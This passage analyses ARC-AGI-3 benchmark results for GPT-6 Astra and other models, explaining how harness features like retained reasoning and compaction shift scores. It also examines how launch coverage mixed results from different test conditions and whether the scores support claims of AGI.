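OpenAI's July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol is the best available evidence on how another model does with these features. Sol's official score had puzzled the company. The model could hardly play ARC Prize's puzzles, even though it had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen and had won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff.

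OpenAI rebuilt the harness with its Responses API, turned on retained reasoning and compaction, and ran Sol at max effort on the Public set. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

| Model, at max effort | Without the two features | With both features | Gain (points) |
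|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Public set | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Semi-Private set | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Both models gained a lot, but their final scores were 60 points apart. Sol recovered 29% of the points it had been missing and Astra recovered 96%, so similar settings don't bring every model near the maximum score.

These figures also allow a rough division of credit for the whole rise from Sol without the features to Astra with them. The answer depends on which change comes first:

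- **Model first.** On the Semi-Private set, replacing Sol with Astra adds 54.9 points, and switching to the adapter adds another 35.9. The model gets 60% of the credit.
- **Harness first.** On the Public set, turning on the features adds 25.0 points for Sol. Replacing Sol with Astra then adds 60.3, using Astra's Semi-Private score. The model gets 71%.

The two answers differ because the contributions of the model and the harness don't simply add up. Preserved reasoning helps a model more when it reasons well. The model accounts for the larger share either way. This doesn't change the explanation of the gap between Astra's own two scores, because both used the same model.

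The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI ran Sol and ARC Prize ran Astra, and their implementations may have differed, for example in when they compacted the record. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to get a good score from Sol, so a careless set-up is unlikely to explain the 38.3%.

The games differed too. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets and expects the Semi-Private score to be higher. Adding all 15 points to Sol's score would give 53.3%, still 45 points below Astra, and the harness and the model would then contribute about equally. But Sol did worse on the Semi-Private set than on the Public set in the official harness, so adding all 15 points seems generous to Sol.

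Sol has also scored well above 38.3%. It scored 99.0 on the public games in VISTA, the harness with images and a searchable record of old frames, and 94.8% to 100% in four runs by Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents. A more helpful harness can apparently make up much of the difference for a weaker model, though Astra reached 99.9% with only the two general features.

### Scores in the official harness over time

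The Standard harness, which ARC Prize called its official harness before September, allows models to be compared over a longer period. On the Semi-Private set, ARC Prize measured 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, and Astra reached 62.7% at the start of September. None of these scores depended on the Provider Adapter.

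ARC Prize credited Opus 5's jump in score to the model itself. According to The Decoder, the foundation said stronger logical reasoning let the model explore, plan and act more independently in unfamiliar games. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It also translated tasks into algebraic notation, which ARC Prize had not seen in earlier models and later found in a denser form in Astra's notes.

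The harness may have changed slightly over time. ARC Prize changed the wording about notes between April and late September, which could have helped Astra. Opus 5 may have benefited from a different API, although The Decoder reported that ARC Prize said its official scores involve no provider-specific settings. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because it had little time before the release, so the score of 30.2% may understate the model's ability.

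These problems make the individual steps uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for a rise from under 1% to over 60%, especially since the Standard harness was still discarding private reasoning when Astra played. The models improved a great deal, perhaps in reasoning about the games, in taking notes, or both.

### Which feature did the work

No published ablation separates the effect of retained reasoning on Astra's score from the effect of compaction. A complete test would need four versions of the harness, one for each combination of the two features, and results exist for only two of them. The scores here are from the runs at high effort.

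| | Harness drops the oldest messages | Harness compacts the record |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning discarded | 54.8% (Standard) | No result |
| Private reasoning retained | No result | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

If one of the missing scores were close to 99.9% and the other close to 54.8%, a single feature would explain nearly all of the gap. If both were close to 99.9%, either feature alone would be enough. If both were low, Astra would need both features.

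OpenAI first described the effect of retained reasoning on Sol, then said "the next improvement" came from compaction, which raised the score and further reduced output tokens. Both features seem to have helped Sol, but OpenAI published only the score with both enabled.

Compaction can have a large effect without retained reasoning. In Lencevicius's runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, summaries added 54 points even though the harness discarded private reasoning throughout. But those runs used a weaker model on four games, and the summaries came from the user's software, so they don't show how much compaction without retained reasoning would change Astra's score.

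Compaction and retained reasoning are also hard to separate completely, because OpenAI's compaction carries forward earlier reasoning as well as the state of the task. A harness that compacts the record might therefore keep some private reasoning even if it is meant to discard all of it. A clean test would have to remove the reasoning before each compaction.

ARC Prize or OpenAI could afford such a test. If the cost of each of the two missing high-effort runs fell between the costs of the two existing ones, together they would cost between $37,600 and $81,400 at retail prices. Using the 25 public games instead of the 55 Semi-Private ones would cut that by more than half.

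ARC Prize publishes replays of the exact runs its models played, so a partial answer might be possible without new runs. Truncation and compaction have no effect until the record reaches its limit, which takes about 40 moves if each move adds one full frame. Until then, the main difference between the two harnesses is retained reasoning. If Astra needs fewer actions with the adapter during those first moves, retained reasoning is helping. If the runs look alike until about move 40 and then diverge, the handling of old messages is the likelier cause.

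This comparison would have its own problems. First levels are easy, so Astra might do well on them in either harness. Animations can fill the record in as few as six moves. And the invitation to take notes could affect play from the first move.

### The runs at effort "none"

In ARC Prize's table, Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. If Astra really did no private reasoning at that setting, retained reasoning can't explain the gap, and compaction becomes the obvious candidate.

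There are at least three ways to explain the result:

- **The setting had no effect.** Astra may have used its default effort, perhaps medium, in which case it had plenty of reasoning to retain.
- **Astra did its working in the visible replies.** Both harnesses keep visible text at first, but the Standard harness eventually deletes it, while the adapter compacts it. The gap would then come mostly from compaction.
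- **Astra reasoned only during compaction.** The effort setting may govern the model's moves but not the separate pass in which it condenses the record. OpenAI has not described how the two interact.

In the Standard harness, the "none" run closely resembles the medium run, which favours the first explanation. With the adapter, however, "none" looks like a real step below "low". The cost rose by 10% from medium to low and by another 10% from low to "none". The "none" run also had the lowest adapter score of the six, although the margin could be noise.

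The setting may have worked in only one harness, since the two use the API differently. One of these patterns may also be a coincidence, which is hard to rule out with one run per setting.

Token counts would probably settle the question. OpenAI's API reports private reasoning tokens separately from the rest of the output, and ARC Prize needs token counts to calculate costs.

| Explanation | Private reasoning tokens at "none" | Visible replies at "none" |
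|---|---|---|
| The setting had no effect | About as many as at the default effort | About as long as at the default effort |
| Astra worked in its visible replies | None, or very few | Much longer than at other efforts |
| Astra reasoned only during compaction | Few during moves, many in compaction passes | Possibly short |

ARC Prize's configuration files specify the reasoning level for each model, so they could show what the harness requested but not what OpenAI's servers did with the request. Repeating the runs would be difficult because OpenAI's API now rejects the reasoning level "none" for Astra.

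The Next Web treated this row as its strongest evidence and concluded that "the scaffolding outperformed the reasoning dial outright." The conclusion doesn't depend on the doubtful row, because Astra at "low" scored 98.0% with the adapter, 35 points above the best Standard run.

But "outright" is too strong, because raising the effort from low to max in the Standard harness added 45.2 points, more than the 35.9 that the adapter added at max. With the adapter, the same increase added only 0.6 points. Effort and memory seem to be partial substitutes. A model that has lost its earlier conclusions can recover some of them by thinking longer before each move, but a model that still has them gains little from doing so, at least in games it already plays almost perfectly.

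### Later models in both harnesses

ARC Prize has since tested newer models in both harnesses. In an article on the foundation's 4 December announcement, Faisal gave both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score in the table comes from ARC Prize's results list. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra's headline scores for comparison.

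| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The results list also confirms the adapter scores that Faisal reported for GPT-6.2 (100.00%) and Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%). It gives only one figure per model and doesn't name the harness, but Fable's 97.72% is almost certainly an adapter score too, because it is far above the model's Standard score. Faisal's article is the only source for the three newer models' Standard scores, so those are less certain.

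If those scores are right, the gap is not unique to OpenAI, since Google's model lost even more than Astra did without its provider's features. Faisal wrote that the surrounding software can change a score as much as the model does, and that is true for these strong models. Changing the harness moved their scores by 16 to 48 points, while the models differed from each other by at most 31 points in the Standard harness and 2.5 with the adapters.

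The adapter probably doesn't give weaker models high scores. The same results list has Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, and both models came out after ARC Prize had announced that it would report results from both harnesses. If these are adapter scores, as the one for Fable 5.2 seems to be, then one Claude model reached nearly 98% with Anthropic's features and Haiku stayed below 3%. That would be the clearest evidence that the adapter can't supply the ability to play. But ARC Prize may have tested Haiku only in the Standard harness, in which case its score has no bearing on the adapter.

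The order of the top two newer models also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness, equivalent to six complete games, and trails it by 2.3 points with the adapters. That deficit is little more than one game, so a single unlucky game could produce it. Scores are also capped at 100%, so the adapter results can't show how far ahead GPT-6.2 might be on harder games. The safer conclusion is that Fable's lead disappears with the adapters, and it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is the better player under those conditions.

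Fable may lose less in the Standard harness because it writes more of its reasoning in its visible replies, or because it is better at choosing what to record. The replays could help test this by showing whether Fable's notes contain more rules, evidence and rejected ideas than Astra's. The adapter scores are less useful because Fable scored 97.7% with Anthropic's features, while GPT-6.2 scored 100% with OpenAI's. Nobody can run Fable with OpenAI's compaction to separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

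## What each score can fairly be used to claim

Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in one harness and trails it in the other, so which model plays better depends on the harness. Most of the claims people have made about GPT-6 Astra based on its two scores also depend on the harness.

| Claim | Score that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Astra plays unfamiliar games better than another model through the same interface | 62.7%, compared with the other model's Standard score |
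| Astra plays them almost perfectly with the memory features OpenAI sells | 99.9% |
| Astra has general intelligence | Neither score can establish this |

### Comparing models through one interface

ARC Prize tests everyone in the same way to reduce what its policy calls false positives, meaning results that look like progress towards AGI but come from extra information or strategy. A minimal interface offers few ways to add such help. For example, the Standard harness has no compaction threshold to adjust.

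The 62.7% is the right score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because both come from the Semi-Private games, run with ARC Prize's own harness at max effort. Claude Opus 5 is harder to compare because ARC Prize tested it only at high effort. At that setting, Astra scored 54.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%, a gap of 24.6 points, compared with 32.5 points between their best scores. Even this comparison is approximate, because OpenAI and Anthropic each decide what "high" means for their own models.

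The best objection is that giving every model the same interface can still handicap some more than others. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, and it reports that it had already met this problem on another public benchmark, whose generic harness dropped reasoning messages. The later results support the objection, since Gemini 4 Argon lost almost three times as many points in the Standard harness as Fable 5.2 did.

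But no interface suits every model equally, and anyone can read this one's code. Choosing what to write down is also a useful skill. A Standard score is fair evidence that one model plays better than another under these conditions, but it is a poor guide to how well either could play under better ones.

A minimal harness also can't stop a company from training its model on similar games. In a Hacker News discussion of Astra, one user quoted a February post in which Chollet expected models to reach the top of ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. He warned that scores would rise quickly if big labs targeted the benchmark directly, as he said they had with ARC-AGI-2. To counter this, ARC Prize relies on unpublished games and a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also watches the gap between Public and Semi-Private scores for signs of overfitting, but its September post gives no Public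 score for Astra, so readers can't use the post to check that gap.

### Performance with the provider's own features

A developer giving Astra a long task would normally use OpenAI's current API with retained reasoning and compaction, as OpenAI recommends, so the 99.9% is the better guide for them. ARC Prize got that score with features available to any API customer. The 62.7% is more relevant to a developer whose software strips out the reasoning.

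The setup that scored 99.9% is close to real use but not identical. Codex gives Astra tools, which the adapter did not, and OpenAI was already moving Codex away from that setup. On launch day, it announced an experimental alternative to compaction, which can lose details such as why a fix failed. Astra would instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. This combines the Standard harness's note-taking with a searchable record like PRO-LONG's, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra in Codex within weeks.

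Adapter scores are weakest for comparing companies. If Google's model beats Anthropic's by two points, the cause could be the model or the way its provider condenses old conversations. A company that offers no such features can't benefit from an adapter. Because customers buy the model and the features together, a combined score can support a claim about deployed performance, but it isn't a reliable ranking of the models themselves.

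Because OpenAI encrypts the retained reasoning and the compacted record, ARC Prize also has to trust that the features do only what OpenAI's documentation describes. The Standard harness requires less trust, but still some, because Astra runs on OpenAI's servers in both cases.

### Chollet's rule

Chollet's July rule allows general-purpose API settings that are open to all users, if testers report the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format", The Decoder reported.

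Chollet's ban on knowledge about the format presumably covers only knowledge that helps a player win, because a literal ban would exclude every harness, including ARC Prize's own, which has to tell the model that it is playing a game and how to name an action. On that reading, PRO-LONG's advice about timers and coloured areas breaks the rule, while the Provider Adapter seems to comply. OpenAI offered retained reasoning in its API in 2025, before ARC-AGI-3 came out, and states that the two settings do not specifically target the benchmark.

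An earlier dispute shows how hard the rule can be to apply. *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* presented results from a harness by the company Symbolica, whose developers said it wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied on Hacker News that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts, which Symbolica had published. But OpenAI's compaction runs on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders can't inspect any instructions it uses.

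Readers can see from the reported settings that two scores come from different conditions, but they can't work out what the scores would have been under the same conditions. Resolving what Chollet called "a potential parity issue" between providers requires a second test with a shared interface.

In September, ARC Prize announced that it would report both Standard and Provider Adapter results on its leaderboard, each clearly labelled. Reporting both is a better answer to the dispute than choosing one harness, because readers can use the Standard score to compare models and the Provider Adapter score to judge the performance a customer would get.

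Despite the announcement, ARC Prize's testing policy says only that it "may" report both scores. In November, its results list gave one score per model and didn't name the harness, so Astra's 99.95% appeared in the same column as 30.16% for Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. A chart of those three scores would compare results from different tests.

### The same procedure for people and models

ARC Prize aims to give people and AI systems exactly the same testing procedure. Both get the same available actions and neither gets a description of the rules, but other conditions differ.

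| | Human testers | Astra, Standard harness | Astra, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts from earlier moves | Kept in memory | Lost unless written down | Kept, later condensed |
| Exact copies of earlier frames | No | Yes, the most recent | Yes, until compaction |
| Written notes | No scratch pad | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to run code | No | No | No |
| Form of the grid | Picture | Numbers | Numbers |
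| Time per game | About 10 minutes on average | No similar limit | No similar limit |

The adapter is closer to the human test in the way that matters most for learning a game, because it lets the player keep earlier thoughts. The match isn't exact, since Astra can think for any length of time and the testers could see the grid at a glance. Adding a code interpreter, as PRO-LONG does, would make the comparison much less equal.

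The comparison with people should therefore use the adapter score. Kamradt's statement that Astra had effectively reached human parity is reasonable if it refers to the adapter results, in which Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels. Astra's Standard scores do not support the statement.

### How the coverage mixed the tests

The most widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. It appears in the results table on OpenAI's launch page, which also lists 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote mentions that Astra ran in a harness with two changed settings, but not that the other two models ran without those changes.

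An earlier version of the page seems to have included an estimate of Sol's score with the same harness. On Hacker News, intenex called the table "extremely misleading" and quoted a note in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%". The copy from 5 September doesn't include that note's estimate.

| Comparison | Astra | Sol | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's table | 99.9%, adapter | 7.8%, Standard | 92.1 |
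| Both in the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 54.9 |
| Both with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | About 30%, estimated | About 70 |

Astra is far ahead in every row, so the improvement is real, but the mixed comparison exaggerates it. The Next Web used that comparison in its launch coverage without mentioning the harnesses and relied on it again in a follow-up about human parity, but later acknowledged both mistakes.

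Some journalists avoided the problem from the start. On launch day, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) warned that the other models could have run under different configurations. Buntz's headline put the 62.7% first and also mentioned the adapter.

The mix-up went further in *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. It said Astra had jumped from 0.51% half a year earlier to 99.9%, far above a human average of 48%. The 0.51% was another model's score, the best verified result of any model when the benchmark came out in March, as Zeng and colleagues note, and it came from the official harness. The 48% is OpenAI's estimate for the average tester and probably rests on the public games, whereas Astra's score comes from the Semi-Private ones. The three numbers therefore aren't directly comparable, although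 Astra would surely beat the average tester on either set of games.

#### Did Sol beat Opus 5 in July?

The July comparison has more faults than the September one. The Decoder's headline said OpenAI claimed that Sol beat Opus 5, and the article compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Almost every test condition that could matter differed between the two scores.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
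|---|---|---|
| Score | 38.3% | 30.2% |
| Games | 25 Public | 55 Semi-Private |
| Harness | OpenAI's, with both features | ARC Prize's official harness |
| Reasoning effort | max | high |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | ARC Prize |

In its post, OpenAI says the 38.3% comes from the Public set and doesn't mention Opus 5. The Decoder also cites X as a source, so the claim about Opus 5 may have come from a post there.

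The difference in games probably favoured Sol. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the Public set and 7.8% on the Semi-Private set. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier Anthropic model also scored higher on the Public set, with 4.9% compared with 1.4%, and explains that the foundation designed the public games to be easier.

The July figures support OpenAI's claim that the two settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games, but they don't show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5. Without OpenAI's features, Sol scored 5.5 points lower on the Semi-Private games than on the public ones. A rough correction puts its Semi-Private score with the features at 32.8% if it lost the same number of points, or about 22% if it lost the same proportion. OpenAI's later estimate of about 30% lies between the two and almost exactly matches Opus 5's score.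 Opus 5 might also have scored higher at max effort.

#### The revised launch figure

Forlini reported in Fortune that OpenAI changed several results around the launch, including Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in the draft for journalists. OpenAI replied that it always verifies evaluations before publication and that such changes are normal.

For this benchmark the explanation is convincing, because ARC Prize's table lists both 98.6% and 99.9%, at different effort settings. The change made the figure slightly more flattering. Picking the best of six noisy runs tends to overstate what a typical run would achieve, and Astra's six adapter runs averaged 98.3%, compared with the best run's 99.9%. That 1.6-point gap matters little beside the choice of harness. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at Snorkel AI whom Forlini interviewed, suggested that companies should say what changed whenever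 they revise a score. Here, a note such as "now shows the run at high effort" would have been enough.

Forlini's article wrongly describes the harness behind the 99.9% as "a set of tools the model can use to complete tasks". The adapter adds memory features but no tools.

### Is Astra AGI?

Franzen reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that, because playing its games isn't economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system can learn any skill that a person can learn, and the games test a small part of that.

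The evidence on economically valuable work was incomplete because OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks, as the news site EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. The results it did publish were uneven. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with Sol's 18.1%, but 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, a broad measure by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with Sol's 60.9. A large gain on ARC-AGI-3 evidently doesn't imply a similar gain on every other benchmark.

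ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do, but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". One reason it gave was that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

On Hacker News, intenex argued that a system with a nearly perfect score on the best-known test of progress towards AGI must effectively be AGI, even if it needs a harness to get that score. ARC Prize had rejected this kind of inference long before Astra, so it is not moving the goalposts by rejecting it now. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published in December 2024 about an earlier OpenAI model, Chollet wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI".

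The foundation expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness, so the 62.7% counts against calling Astra AGI. Even 100% wouldn't have settled the matter in its favour, because the foundation doesn't treat passing the benchmark as proof of AGI. Someone who considers the Standard harness an unfair handicap can reject the foundation's criterion and cite the 99.9% instead, but that is a near-perfect score on only one narrow kind of task.

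Marcus also found the result impressive but did not accept it as proof of AGI. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers are easy to verify. He called his assessment very tentative because OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system works and sceptics hadn't had early access to it.
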